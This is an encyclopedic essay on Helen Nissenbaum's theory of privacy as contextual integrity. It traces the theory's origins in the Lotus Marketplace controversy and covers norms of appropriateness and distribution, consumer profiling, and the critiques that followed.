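# Helen Nissenbaum's "Privacy as Contextual Integrity" (2004) and the origin of the framework

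## The problem of privacy in public and the case against the public/private line

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in a 2004 law review article. In this theory, personal information belongs to recognisable social settings, such as medicine, friendship or shopping. Each setting has written or unwritten norms about what people may reveal there and pass on, and people keep their privacy when information flows according to those norms. Privacy is therefore not the same as secrecy or control over one's own data. Diamantis attacks the theory in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* (2025) but calls it perhaps the dominant one among academics. He notes that the 2004 article still ranks fifth for yearly accesses on the legal database HeinOnline among articles with "privacy" in the title.

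In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) argued that the leading approaches to privacy give unsatisfactory answers about public surveillance, the monitoring of people in public by video, data collection or online tracking. The article appeared in a Washington Law Review symposium on technology, values and the justice system. The University of Washington's announcement of the conference of that name listed Nissenbaum, then a professor at New York University, as a speaker and described a sharp debate over putting court records online. Her earlier *Toward an approach to privacy in public* (1997) introduced "privacy in public" as a problem outside the scope of the dominant theories. *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (Nissenbaum, 1998) diagnosed the problem in full and first defined contextual integrity.

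The main example in the 1998 paper is Lotus Marketplace: Households, a CD-ROM database announced in April 1990 by Lotus Development Corporation, a large software maker, and Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus. It would cover about 120 million people in the United States, listing each person's name, address, type of dwelling, marital status, gender, age, household income, lifestyle and propensity to buy. Some of this information was inferred. The Christian Science Monitor (1990) reported a price of $695, which small firms could afford. Reason magazine explained that the owner of a new restaurant could use the database to get a list of young, affluent people living nearby. The companies received about 30,000 letters of protest and cancelled the product in January 1991, before it went on sale.

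The companies did not admit any wrongdoing. *Press Release of Lotus Decision on Household Database* (Forrette, 1991) is a copy of their statement posted to a Usenet discussion group. In it, Lotus's president, Jim Manzi, maintained that the data and its controls "preserved consumer privacy". The companies had left out telephone numbers, actual incomes, credit data and purchase histories, had planned to sell only to legitimate businesses, and had offered people ways to remove their names. They attributed their decision to public misunderstanding and the cost of correcting it.

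In Nissenbaum's view, this victory settled nothing, because there was no agreement that the product violated privacy and no account of why it would have. The cancellation therefore gave little help with later databases, and by 1998 commercial practice had gone far beyond what Lotus planned. Campaigners had to fight each case from scratch, and the result depended on who had the most energy and the strongest lobby.

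### Three principles that miss the case

Political theorists have long divided social life into a public part and a private part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Privacy* traces this division to Aristotle, who distinguished the *polis*, the sphere of politics, from the *oikos*, the household. Locke and Mill later used a similar division to separate the government's business from what people may regulate for themselves.

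"Public" and "private" do not always mark the same distinction. Nissenbaum points out that "private" sometimes refers to family and intimate life as opposed to the wider community, and sometimes to citizens and companies as opposed to the state. A supermarket is public in the first sense and private in the second. In an example she takes from Stanley Benn and Gerald Gaus, a living room is private in relation to the street but public in relation to the bedrooms. Marx (2001), in *Murky Conceptual Waters*, likewise objected that debates about surveillance often treat the distinction as one rigid, universal dichotomy. All these uses presuppose a boundary, and most theorists place privacy on the private side of it.

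In the 2004 article, Nissenbaum identified three principles in American privacy protection, each drawing on such a dichotomy. *Privacy in Context*, Radics's (2009) lecture slides on the article, lists each principle with its related laws.

The principle with the longest constitutional history limits what government agents may do. Its sources include the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Privacy Act of 1974. This focus made sense when only the state had the computers and staff to keep files on everyone. When the Social Science Research Council proposed a Federal Data Center in 1965 to coordinate government statistics, critics immediately saw the danger. But the principle does not cover the database that Lotus and Equifax planned, because both were companies and their customers would have been companies too.

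A separate principle restricts access to sensitive information. Statutes protect particular kinds of record, including student files, bank records, health information and video rentals. Congress hastily passed the law on video rentals after a newspaper published Robert Bork's rental records during the Senate hearings on his nomination to the Supreme Court. Nissenbaum cites the episode as a sign that the policy is piecemeal. A home address, or the fact that someone lives in a detached house, is not sensitive in this sense. Radics lists "credit headers", the identifying details at the top of a credit report, among the doubtful cases.

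The last principle protects places, above all the home, and nobody had to enter a home to compile Marketplace. Zimmer, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 1)*, applies the same reasoning to the road: driving is a public act and a licence plate is openly displayed, so a system that records the plate at a tollbooth does not intrude on anything private. Radics's slide applying all three principles to public surveillance ends with the ironic verdict "No privacy problems!"

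American courts have a test for privacy based on whether a person actually expects it and whether society accepts that expectation as reasonable. The wording does not limit the test to homes or secrets, so it might have covered privacy in public. But judges have tended to treat exposure to public view as giving up the expectation, and many philosophers have agreed with them.

### Why theorists overlooked the problem

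In 1998, Nissenbaum divided the reasons into conceptual, empirical and normative ones. The conceptual reason is that if privacy belongs to the private realm by definition, "privacy in public" sounds like a contradiction. The philosopher William Parent accepted this. He limited the right to privacy to personal information that is not documented in any public source, and held that documented information "cannot without glaring paradox be called private". The legal scholar Tom Gerety worried that the concept of privacy "expands like a gas" and confined it to the intimacies of personal identity.

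Part of Nissenbaum's answer is that a theory of privacy becomes unhelpful or irrelevant if it departs too far from what people ordinarily recognise as a violation. She treats widespread and consistent indignation as a sign that something needs explaining, but not as proof of a wrong, since the people who wrote to Lotus might have been confused or might simply have disliked the product. That seems about as much as 30,000 letters can support. She needs the rest of her argument to refute the executives who said that the public had misunderstood.

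Her empirical reason is that the problem barely existed before cheap computing. She quotes a detective novel in which a murder suspect says he was jogging in Central Park during the killing. Hundreds of people saw him, but he has no alibi because none of them noticed him. She then imagines a man going about his day on 4 April 1997. One person sees him in chinos and a blue polo shirt, another sees him buy three cases of wine, a third overhears him discussing his son's progress with a teacher, and a fourth sees him on a march for gay and lesbian rights. Each observer learns little about him. Computers removed the practical limits on how much anyone could record, how thoroughly they could analyse it and how long they could keep it.

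Public records changed in the same way. Birth, marriage, property and court records had long been open, but anyone who wanted them had to travel to the courthouse and copy them by hand, and this inconvenience protected privacy. Once an agency puts the records on a network, they become much more public, although their legal status has not changed. The conference at the University of Washington took up this dispute over court files.

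This is a convincing account of why philosophers were slow, with one qualification. Sloan and Warner, in *The Self, the Stasi, the NSA*, trace the idea of privacy in public more than a century to the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that people voluntarily limit what they know of one another when they interact in social and commercial roles. So theorists could have seen what was worth protecting well before the databases appeared, but they lacked a threat serious enough to make them write about it.

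### The knock-down argument

The normative reason is the hardest to answer because it is an argument rather than an oversight. Nissenbaum calls it the "knock-down" argument, after its effect on philosophers, judges and business. If you walk downtown in a red sweater, you have chosen to let anyone there know what you are wearing. You cannot reasonably ask for that information back, and you would wrong other people if you tried, because you would have to stop them from looking, remembering and talking. The information is also trivial, so even a weak interest of theirs outweighs yours.

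Part of this argument is that you waived your claim by showing the sweater. The other part rests on other people's liberty and would hold even if you had waived nothing. The argument is strong because either part seems sufficient alone. Defenders of privacy have accepted it too. Jeffrey Reiman, who thought privacy essential to forming a self, conceded that the practice of privacy does not include a right "never to be seen even on a crowded street". Lotus's executives defended themselves with a version of the argument, saying that they had drawn only on the public domain and had breached no private realm.

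Courts have applied this reasoning to household trash. In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), police in Laguna Beach suspected a man named Greenwood of dealing drugs. An investigator asked the regular trash collector to pick up the opaque bags Greenwood had left at the curb and hand them over without mixing them with anyone else's. She found signs of drug use in the bags and used them to obtain a warrant, and the police then found cocaine and hashish in the house. The US Supreme Court held, six to two, that searching the bags required no warrant. The majority accepted that Greenwood might well not have expected the police to see the contents. But they ruled that society would not accept his expectation as reasonable, because "animals, children, scavengers, snoops" can all get at a bag on the street and because he had put it there to give to a third party.

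In *Florida v. Riley* (1989), the US Supreme Court applied the same logic to a man's own land. Riley kept a greenhouse a few yards behind his mobile home, inside a wire fence with a "DO NOT ENTER" sign. Trees and the home hid the contents from the ground, but two roof panels were missing. An officer circled in a helicopter at 400 feet, looked through the gaps and saw what he took to be marijuana. Four justices found no search, because any member of the public could lawfully have flown there and seen it. Justice O'Connor supplied the fifth vote, but she thought the test should be whether the public travels at that height "with sufficient regularity", rather than whether the flight was legal. She thought that it probably did, and Riley had offered no evidence that it did not.

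Both cases involved police officers investigating crimes, so they fell under the principle that restrains government, where American law protects privacy most firmly. The privacy claims still failed because what the police found was exposed to the public. The Fourth Amendment does not bind a company that collects addresses and shopping habits, so the company can use the same argument even more effectively.

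### Being seen and being compiled

Defenders of data collection say that people consented to "it", and Nissenbaum replies by asking what "it" refers to. She argues that people who expose something to observation do not necessarily give up control over it. Shoppers in a supermarket accept that other shoppers will see into their carts, but they have not agreed that anyone may record the contents, sell the data to third and fourth parties, combine it with other records and use the result to model and manipulate their behaviour. Similarly, a woman who buys a pregnancy test may be unable to hide it from the people in the queue, but she has not agreed to the publication of her sexual behaviour.

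This reply works well against the waiver half of the knock-down argument. It accepts that passers-by may look at someone's red sweater, remember it and gossip about it, and denies only that this permission extends to a database. It also exposes a weak step in the court decisions, which tend to treat accepting a risk as consent. Nissenbaum cites *United States v. Scott* (1992), in which tax agents pieced together documents that the defendant had shredded into strips 5/32 of an inch wide. The appeals court held that by putting the strips in the garbage he had consciously accepted the risk that someone would decipher them. But people can accept a risk without consenting to the outcome, as they do with theft when they park on the street.

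O'Connor's concurrence in *Riley* lends some unintended support to Nissenbaum's argument. O'Connor wrote that people can fence their yards off from the road but can't block every view from the air without giving up the enjoyment of the yard. The shopper is in much the same position, because if she can avoid exposure only by no longer buying groceries, her exposure is poor evidence that she consented to it.

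The liberty half of the argument is harder to answer. The woman in the queue didn't need anyone's permission to see the pregnancy test, and she needs none to write down what she saw. If she may do that without consent, it is unclear why a company should need consent to do it ten million times. Pointing out that shoppers never agreed does not answer this, because under this argument their agreement was never required.

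To answer this objection, Nissenbaum has to show that compiling information does something that looking does not, which she tries to show in her discussion of aggregation. She borrows an example from Larry Hunter, a computer scientist. A man looking out of his window at the street is doing nothing sinister. If he and all his neighbours write down everything they see, then pool and sort their notes, they end up with a detailed profile of everyone who passes. The profile reveals more than the separate notes did, because it supports inferences about who a person's friends are, whether she is faithful, and how much money she must have to live where she does. "Out of worthless bits information", Nissenbaum writes, "we may sew assemblages that are rich in value", a line that *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) still quotes. Such profiles help their owners predict and steer people, which endangers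 the autonomy that theorists had always given as a reason for protecting the intimate sphere. The compiled information is therefore no longer trivial, and the balance need not favour the observer.

This is a good answer, but more limited than the name "knock-down" suggests. It restores some weight to privacy but doesn't establish how much. Some compilations will still be harmless or justified despite their drawbacks, and Nissenbaum leaves the criteria for identifying them to the courts and later theorists.

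She also addresses the practical worry that nobody can order people in a crowd not to look. She replies that intellectual property law already separates exposure from control, since patents and copyright let people show their work publicly without surrendering it. The comparison shows that such rules are possible, but it is less helpful as a model because copyright protects an author's expression while leaving the underlying facts free for anyone to use, and most of what a data broker holds about a person is factual.

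### The first definition and its gaps

If the line between public and private does not show which uses of information are wrong, another test is needed. Nissenbaum starts from how people behave. They tell doctors about their bodies, loan officers about their finances and close friends about their romances without feeling any loss of privacy. But they resent it when a stranger in a public square asks their name, or when a shop clerk asks for their address on a cash purchase, as Radio Shack clerks routinely did. People can therefore share intimate information willingly and still object to giving their name, which is awkward for any theory that judges privacy violations by how sensitive the information is.

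Nissenbaum explains this pattern by the norms, explicit and implicit, that govern how much information, and what type, is fitting in a given situation or relationship. When people respect these norms, "contextual integrity is maintained"; breaking them violates it. The definition covers all information, so no information is exempt from these norms. It also gives people a reason to be angry about the trade in personal data even when the data is not secret. When a supermarket sells a list of a shopper's purchases to a service that markets magazine subscriptions, it moves the information out of the setting in which the shopper revealed it. The same explanation fits the public's reaction to the murder of the actress Rebecca Schaeffer, whose killer had traced her through drivers' records. On this account, people were indignant about the records as well as the killing because drivers had supplied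 those details to a licensing agency.

The idea had forerunners. James Rachels argued in 1975 that each kind of relationship carries a conception of what the parties ought to know about each other. Ferdinand Schoeman described a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality from family and co-workers in Sacramento, and he doubted that appearing in one public place waives her claims in another. Nissenbaum (2007) later said that norms of this kind had been "in the air" before she named them. A trace of the idea also appears in Justice Brennan's dissent in *Greenwood*. The majority had considered who could get to the garbage, but Brennan appealed to a norm, objecting that going through another person's trash offends "commonly accepted notions of civilized behavior".

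The 1998 definition mentions only what information fits a setting. Nissenbaum addressed where information may travel afterwards in the 2004 article, which divided the norms into two kinds. She acknowledged larger omissions in the 1998 paper. She had no "ready theory about contexts" or about the norms that belong to them, and she left open whether those norms are set by agreement between the parties, by one party's authority, or by the surrounding culture. She also saw that at least some of the norms must protect something of independent value, since otherwise a critic could call them mere convention and wait for people to get used to surveillance. Rachels and Schoeman made it plausible that such values exist. Nissenbaum offered principles to guide a theory of privacy in public, but she said the paper did not yet contain the theory from which a right to it would follow.

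## The two kinds of norm, and what they say about consumer profiling

In 1998 Nissenbaum defined privacy by the norms of a setting but had no theory of settings or their norms. The 2004 article began to supply one. Zimmer, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, quotes its central claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow". Someone who leaves her house therefore moves from the norms of family life to those of the street, the shop or the bank.

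The claim is about areas of life, not every possible transfer of information. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Severin Engelmann and Nissenbaum deny that norms govern all possible flows. The gaps matter a lot for new ways of processing data, but little in medicine or friendship, where the obligations are old and familiar.

### Contexts and their norms

Nissenbaum calls these areas "contexts". She lists ordinary activities such as going to work, seeing a doctor, attending religious services, voting and shopping, and holds that each belongs to a realm with its own norms for roles, expectations and actions. Many of these norms do not concern information. In Zimmer's examples, a worshipper may hug a stranger at a religious service but not in a grocery store, and a judge may accept a birthday present from a colleague but not from a lawyer arguing a case before her. Other norms concern what people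 may know. An airline has to ask where a passenger is going, but it should not ask whom she is going to meet.

In 2007 Nissenbaum stressed that a context also has purposes. She imagined a visitor from outer space who reports home on a hospital, describing who works there and what they typically do, but omits that it exists to relieve illness. His audience could not make sense of the report. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019), she warned against thinking of a context as a place. Medicine usually happens in hospitals, but two old friends talking in a hospital cafeteria are following the norms of friendship.

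Other philosophers had divided social life in similar ways. The 2004 article builds on Michael Walzer's idea of "spheres of justice". In 1998 Nissenbaum had credited Jeroen van den Hoven with essentially the same idea as contextual integrity, which he called "spheres of access". She had also pointed to Ferdinand Schoeman's discussion of "spheres of life".

Norms of appropriateness concern the kinds of information that people reveal within a context. Nissenbaum defines them by what is "allowable, expected, or even demanded to be revealed", so they can require disclosure as well as forbid it. An employer may expect an applicant to describe her education and past jobs, but not her sexual orientation. Asking about marital status is inappropriate in an interview for a bank manager's job but ordinary on a date.

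Norms of distribution concern whether and how one party may pass revealed information to another. Radics lists free choice, discretion, confidentiality, need, entitlement and obligation as possible terms for passing it on. Contextual integrity holds only if people respect both kinds of norm. Shmatikov writes in the lecture slides *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security* that infringing any of the norms violates contextual integrity.

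Medicine shows why the rule needs both kinds of norm. A patient tells her doctor about her symptoms and her family's illnesses, as the norms of appropriateness in medicine require. Her salary would be inappropriate to discuss there, though a financial adviser would need to know it. The doctor may then describe the symptoms and family history to other doctors to help with the diagnosis but, according to Zimmer, may not give them the patient's name. Zimmer presumably means an informal consultation, since a referral would normally include the name.

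The contrast is sharper in friendship. Friends may tell each other almost anything, including their political opinions, their moods and perhaps their sexual histories, but someone who confides in a friend about a troubled marriage will be angry to learn that the friend has told others.

The 1998 definition could not easily explain this anger. It covered only whether information fit a situation, so it worked best when information ended up somewhere it didn't belong. But suppose the friend repeated the story to another friend. Marital trouble is an appropriate subject between friends, and the story never left the context of friendship. The friend was wrong to pass it on, which violated a norm of distribution. The older definition could account for this by treating each pair of friends as a separate setting, but it would then need a norm for every pair.

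Nissenbaum had already raised the issue of distribution in 1998. She complained that companies passed information on without authorisation, and she cited the confidentiality of doctors and clergy as a precedent for wider protection. She also drew on James Rachels, who thought that a right to privacy should cover whether, when and with whom people share information. The 2004 article made this concern part of the definition. Later versions of the theory merged the two kinds of norm. In 2007 Nissenbaum explained that she had first kept them apart because the type of information has an especially strong influence on whether people judge that someone has violated a norm.

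### The supermarket and the magazine list

Nissenbaum's supermarket example comes from the 1998 paper, written before she distinguished the two kinds of norm, but it shows well how they work together. A supermarket records a shopper's purchases and sells the record to a list service for magazine subscriptions.

The context is shopping. In a 2007 description of a store, Nissenbaum names customers, sales assistants, floor managers, stock staff and owners as possible roles. The list service fills none of them.

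Most of what the store collects is appropriate. A cashier has to see the goods to charge for them, and the store has to know what it has sold to restock. Collecting the shopper's identity is more doubtful, because a cash customer doesn't need to give her name. But the record is of little use to a magazine seller without a name or address, which loyalty cards let the store add. The legal scholar James Boyle, whom Nissenbaum quotes, thought supermarkets gave discounts to cardholders because the cards let the stores match purchases with demographic information. A shopper who takes a card has at least chosen to identify herself to the store, so the store may not have broken any norm of appropriateness.

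The shopper revealed her purchases in order to buy groceries. If the norms of shopping let the store use the record of those purchases only for its own business, selling it breaks a norm of distribution. This violates contextual integrity even if everything the store collected was appropriate and none of it was intimate.

A fellow shopper who glances into the cart learns some of the same facts without violating any norm. Shoppers expect others to look, and the person behind them in the queue will probably soon forget what she saw. In 2019 Nissenbaum argued that ten people seeing a cart on ten occasions does not affect privacy in the same way as one party recording and storing the contents. This distinction gives her a better reply to the "knock-down" argument, which appeals to the freedom of observers. Because of their role, doctors already accept limits on what they may repeat, and a supermarket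 could likewise have duties as a seller that its customers do not have towards each other.

It is less clear that shops and shoppers share a norm against selling purchase records. Shmatikov includes commercial exchange among the possible principles of distribution, so the framework does not rule out selling information as such. Nissenbaum also writes in her abstract that people have "unsettled intuitions" about shopper cards. She cites a 1990 poll in which 57% of respondents called requests for excessively personal information a major problem for consumers and 33% called them a minor one. That is evidence about what companies collect more than about what they pass on. A norm against the sale is plausible, but the verdict on the supermarket depends on how strong the evidence for that norm is.

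A company can also break a norm of appropriateness without giving anyone a list. In the 1990s *The New York Times* required subscribers to its electronic edition to give their mailing address, gender, age and household income. Nissenbaum mentions that people may resent this request, since a newspaper does not need a reader's income to show her the news. The newspaper then advertised to marketers that 98% of users complied, and offered to tailor messages to segments of them using "third-party data".

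The 2004 article includes a scenario on consumer profiling and data mining. Radics summarises it as a contrast between a single occurrence and the aggregation and analysis of data. Shmatikov's examples of the threat include the data broker ChoicePoint and the credit bureaus. These companies combine records from many sources, which raises a problem that the sale of one supermarket's list does not.

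### When a profile reveals more than its parts

Nissenbaum's 2019 paper repeats a story told by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison. A priest mentions that the first person to confess to him had committed a murder. Later, at a party, a man greets the priest and says he was that first penitent. The priest named nobody and the man said nothing shameful, but a guest who heard both remarks now knows that the man is a murderer.

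By 1998 businesses and governments were combining information on a much larger scale. AT&T compiled specialty directories for customers from records of their calls to 800 numbers, and Citicorp analysed credit card purchases so that it could sell profiles of its cardholders. San Diego County sold a CD-ROM with the names, addresses, occupations, birth dates and political affiliations of 1.25 million voters.

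Nissenbaum made two objections to these practices. The first was that compiling information almost always takes it out of the context where people revealed it, a problem the norms of distribution can deal with. The second was that a profile exposes people in ways that its parts do not, as the neighbours' pooled notes illustrated. Anyone can infer with some confidence that a woman who bought a pregnancy test has recently had sex, or guess how a registered Republican would react to a range of political issues, even though neither person revealed these further facts to anyone.

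This second harm can occur without any transfer between contexts. Target, an American chain of department stores, analysed its customers' purchases to identify those who were pregnant. Customers might accept that Target held their purchase histories, and a shop can appropriately know that they bought toiletries and vitamins. Target could also analyse the data without sharing it. If the two norms apply only to the purchases, Target violated neither. The 2004 wording makes this result hard to avoid, because norms of appropriateness concern information that people reveal, and these customers had not revealed their pregnancies.

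In 2019 Nissenbaum tried to close the gap by arguing that an inferred fact is a type of information with its own norms, however a company learns it. If the norms allow Facebook to know a user's sexual orientation only when the user posts it, Facebook violates them by inferring it from the user's network of friends. Data companies tend to assume that a right to some data includes a right to whatever they can infer from it. Nissenbaum compared this reasoning to defending a fertiliser bomb by saying its ingredients are harmless. The danger of the product can even justify restricting the ingredients, as when the US Department of Homeland Security proposed in 2011 requiring buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate to register.

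This seems a sensible extension of the theory, and it weakens a criticism in *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025). That paper attributes to Nissenbaum the view that contextual integrity excludes information inferred from other data. In 2019 she made a narrower concession, that the theory is hard to apply to raw signals, such as mouse clicks or readings from a phone's motion sensor, because they mean nothing to people until someone interprets them, and people have no norms about them. People do, however, have firm views about who should know of a pregnancy and who should announce it.

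Existing norms are harder to apply to categories that profilers invent. Data brokers use the label "rural everlasting" for older, less educated people of low net worth who live in the countryside. Few of the people it describes can have expectations about who may know they belong to it. Nissenbaum thinks such labels deserve the same scrutiny as familiar ones because both single people out for different treatment, here perhaps fewer discounts or different prices. That is a good reason to object, but it is based on the label's consequences rather than on an existing norm.

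Profiles can also be wrong. Engelmann and Nissenbaum describe a study that used a phone's motion sensor to infer how people were moving, then inferred their emotions from the movement, so a mistake in the first step could carry over into the second. A false label may harm a person even though nobody has learned anything true about her, and it is awkward to describe this as an improper flow of her information.

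The two norms explain part of what is wrong with aggregation. They cover the transfers of information that go into most profiles and, with the 2019 extension, the discovery of facts that people already regard as theirs to tell. They don't explain why it is wrong to sort people into invented categories or to use a profile to manipulate them. Nissenbaum still needs her 1998 argument from autonomy to explain those harms.

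### Public records and radio tags

The article's scenario about putting public records online involves no new type of information. A court file contains the same facts on paper and on a website, so putting it online does not affect the norms of appropriateness. It does change who can get the file and how easily, which Radics summarises as local versus global access. *Information Flows in Online Court Records* (2013) uses the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that most records had on paper. Officials who say the records were always public overlook this difference.

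They can reasonably reply that nobody intended the obscurity. The law let anyone read the file, and the trip to the courthouse was an inconvenience, not a norm. In a debate about drivers' records, privacy advocates answered that officials had opened those records when openness had quite different implications. The New Jersey Supreme Court also acknowledged, in two cases Nissenbaum cites, that the form in which an agency releases records can affect how public they really are. These points make a good case for reconsidering the old rules, but they do not quite show that a norm of distribution already forbade putting the records online.

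The drivers' records that Rebecca Schaeffer's killer used are a clearer case. A state needs information about the people it licenses to drive, so collecting it breaks no norm of appropriateness. But the public outcry that Nissenbaum reported in 1998 suggests that people expected much tighter limits on distribution than the states enforced. After the outcry, Congress passed the Driver's Privacy Protection Act, which restricts the sale of the records, though critics thought it did not go far enough.

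The remaining scenario concerns RFID tags, small devices that transmit an identifying number by radio. In 2007 Nissenbaum applied the framework to the tags that drivers use to pay road tolls. A toll collector taking cash did not know who the drivers were, and at most might briefly remember a car's type and colour, how many people were in it and roughly what time it passed. A tag sends the vehicle's number to a receiver connected to a database of past trips and credit card details. The system therefore collects a new type of information, which raises a question of appropriateness. It also keeps a permanent central record that many other people may be able to consult, which raises a question of distribution.

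Distribution was already a practical worry when Nissenbaum wrote her 1998 paper. Critics of E-ZPass, the electronic toll system on the American East Coast, feared that others would use its records of drivers' whereabouts for unrelated purposes. According to Nissenbaum, the New York Police Department had apparently defeated a proposal to require a subpoena for access to the records.

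## When a new practice may override an old norm

In the 2004 article, Nissenbaum presumed in favour of entrenched norms, those already settled in a context before a new practice arrives. But in a sentence that Diamantis quotes, she allowed for "a successful challenge where adequate reasons exist". The New York police, for example, may have had a good reason for wanting drivers' toll records, because a list of the cars that crossed a bridge on a particular night could help to solve a murder. The fact that drivers did not expect the police to see the list does not settle whether the police should have it.

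The theory would be hard to defend if a new practice could never override an old norm. Nissenbaum explained in 2019 that a rule against every new flow of information would be far too conservative, because many new flows are beneficial. It would also leave her unable to criticise an old norm. She still starts from the old norm because she thinks it probably represents a compromise that people with different interests have already reached.

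### Comparing the norm with the practice

In the 2004 article, Nissenbaum called for a reliable way to judge the "relative moral standing" of an old norm and the practice that breaks it. Diamantis collects the values she proposed for this judgement in that article and in later work. Values such as preventing harm, reducing inequality, and protecting autonomy, freedom, close relationships and democracy usually favour restricting information, while others, such as free speech, efficiency, security and the pursuit of wealth, often favour releasing it.

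In her 2010 book, *Privacy in Context*, Nissenbaum recommended comparing old and new practices by how well each promotes the values of its context. In her 2019 paper, she arranged the evaluation in three layers: the interests of the people affected, then general ethical and political values, then the purposes and values of the context.

Her example in that paper is medical confidentiality. If a hospital starts sending patients' diagnoses to employers considering hiring them, it breaks an entrenched norm, since doctors have sworn for centuries to keep their patients' conditions secret. The presumption is therefore against the new practice. An evaluator then asks who gains and who loses. Patients risk discrimination, embarrassment and lost jobs, while employers get healthier recruits. Drug marketers would like the same information, Nissenbaum adds, as would users of a dating site who want healthy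 partners. She observes that most arguments about privacy consider only such competing interests.

General values also count against the hospital's new practice. A patient who could do the job but loses it because of her diagnosis is treated unfairly, and she can no longer choose whom to tell. The practice also conflicts with the purposes of medicine. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors, move from one doctor to another or stay away altogether, endangering other people's health as well as their own. The old norm should stand because the new practice would make medicine worse at preventing and curing disease, and the employers' gain is not nearly enough to make up for that.

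Whether a new practice is justified can depend on who receives the information. If doctors report cases to public health officials, the officials can pool the reports and trace an outbreak to a toxic chemical or a restaurant with poor hygiene. Nissenbaum thinks the purposes of medicine may justify these reports even when a patient objects.

Medicine is a favourable example because its purposes are fairly clear and nearly everyone shares them. Shopping is harder because stores exist to make a profit as well as to supply their customers, and selling purchase records increases profit and might even lower prices. The purposes of shopping therefore give only a weak reason to forbid the sale. An evaluator has to fall back on general values such as autonomy, which is awkward for a theory designed to deal with consumer profiling.

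### Walzer and the charge of tyranny

In the abstract of the 2004 article, Nissenbaum goes beyond a presumption and concludes that public surveillance violates contextual integrity and, as such, "constitutes injustice and even tyranny". She bases this claim on the work of the American political philosopher Michael Walzer.

Walzer's *Spheres of Justice* (1983) is about how a society should distribute goods, including health care, political office and education. He denied that any single principle could govern all of them. In his view, the members of a society share an understanding of what each good is for, and this understanding determines who should get it. Medical care should go to people who need it, offices to people who are qualified, and ordinary commodities to people who can pay. Walzer could tolerate some people having much more money than others, so long as they could not use it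 to buy votes or court verdicts. He called a good "dominant" when its owners can use it to command goods in other spheres, and he regarded this as tyranny.

Nissenbaum's contexts resemble these spheres, and the charge of tyranny applies quite directly to some uses of information. An employer who buys applicants' medical records, for example, uses wealth to gain improper power in two other spheres. He gets something that medicine does not offer for sale, and he uses it to decide who gets a job that should go to the best-qualified applicant.

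Walzer's objection to using goods from one sphere to gain goods in another does not apply to public surveillance in general. When a supermarket sells a purchase record to a magazine marketer, the whole transaction stays within commerce, and nobody gains an office or a place in a hospital by it. The shopper may have a good complaint, but Walzer's principles don't support it, because they concern how much of a good each person should have. An informational norm limits what one person may learn about another, and people can break it without giving anyone an unfair share of anything.

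The abstract is also in tension with Nissenbaum's own presumption. If a new practice can break a norm and still be better than the norm, breaking the norm cannot amount to injustice. At most it gives grounds for suspecting injustice until someone has compared the two. In a sentence that Diamantis quotes from the body of the article, Nissenbaum makes a weaker claim that is closer to this and is defensible. She writes that people resist abrupt changes because they are "suspicious" that the changes bring injustice or even tyranny.

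By 2019 Nissenbaum relied less on Walzer. She still drew on his work, along with that of social theorists such as Pierre Bourdieu, but she did not commit to any one account of how social life divides. This weakens the theory little. Walzer's principles depend on what a society's members currently believe about each good, so she could not have used them to answer the objection that norms are only conventions.

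### If the norms are only habits

In a footnote to her 1998 paper, Nissenbaum thanked Philip Agre, a scholar of computing, for prodding her to see that the existence of a norm is not enough reason to reject a practice that breaks it. Critics could argue that routine data collection changes what people expect, as Justice O'Connor reasoned that routine flights did.

Her first reply was that some norms protect something of independent value. She relied on James Rachels's point that people decide how close a relationship will be partly by deciding what to reveal in it. Someone who has little control over what others know about her may feel demeaned, powerless or afraid. This is a good reason to have norms about information but a weaker reason to keep the present ones, since people could manage their relationships under many sets of rules.

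The legal scholar Lisa Austin raised the objection in *Privacy and the Question of Technology* (2003). According to Prégent's *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025), she argued that a theory with existing norms as its benchmark cannot show that an established practice reduces privacy. Once people are used to public surveillance, the theory gives them no grounds to call it a loss of privacy. The objection works well against the 1998 definition, under which the only test was whether a norm had been broken. It is weaker against the 2004 version, which also compares practices by their effects on values such as autonomy and equality, so an evaluator can condemn a settled practice that damages them.

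In the standard procedure, an evaluator starts comparing a new practice with the old norm after noticing that the practice departs from it. Prégent points out that if a practice does not appear to depart from a norm, nobody will judge its morality. A company can avoid that judgment by changing its practices slowly enough that nobody notices the departure.

In the 2004 article, Nissenbaum recognised the danger that practices can shift "almost imperceptibly" and bring expectations along with them. In her 2010 book she conceded that her framework appears to offer "no buffer against insidious shifts in practice that ultimately gain acceptance as 'normal'". According to Wong's *Review Essay Helen Nissenbaum's Privacy in Context*, she answered that the structure of social contexts would stop a society from throwing away its privacy "in tiny bits". Internet2 reproduces a passage from the book that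 gives some support for this hope. In it, Nissenbaum writes that people's expectations come from habit and also from confidence that the usual flows of information support the principles by which they organise social life.

This is plausible where a norm serves an obvious purpose. Doctors and patients would probably notice if weaker confidentiality were making medicine worse, and would have reason to resist. A shopper or a pedestrian has much less to notice. The slow erosion that Nissenbaum worried about is therefore most likely in the public places her article was meant to protect.

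O'Neill (2022), in *Contextual Integrity as a General Conceptual Tool for Evaluating Technological Change*, extended the theory from privacy to human values in general and recommended a "principled presumptive conservatism". She appealed to Chesterton's fence, the maxim that people should not remove a fence until they know why someone put it up. Van de Poel (2022), in *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change*, worried that the presumption in favor of existing norms would protect some of them too well, since norms can also survive because they serve the powerful. He added that some harmful technologies break no norm. Coal plants damaged the climate without necessarily disrupting any social norm, and digital technologies can also reinforce existing injustices without disrupting norms.

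In her 2023 reply, O'Neill argued that an old norm whose function nobody understands deserves a lot of caution, while a recent norm, or one whose surroundings have changed, deserves less. Even a very old practice can be overridden. Her example is pregnancy, which people might come to replace with artificial wombs if these greatly improved the health of parents and infants. She granted that some bad technologies do not threaten contextual integrity, and said that an evaluator may then appeal to ethical principles from outside the framework. This gives the right verdict on coal plants, but the verdict depends entirely on those outside principles.

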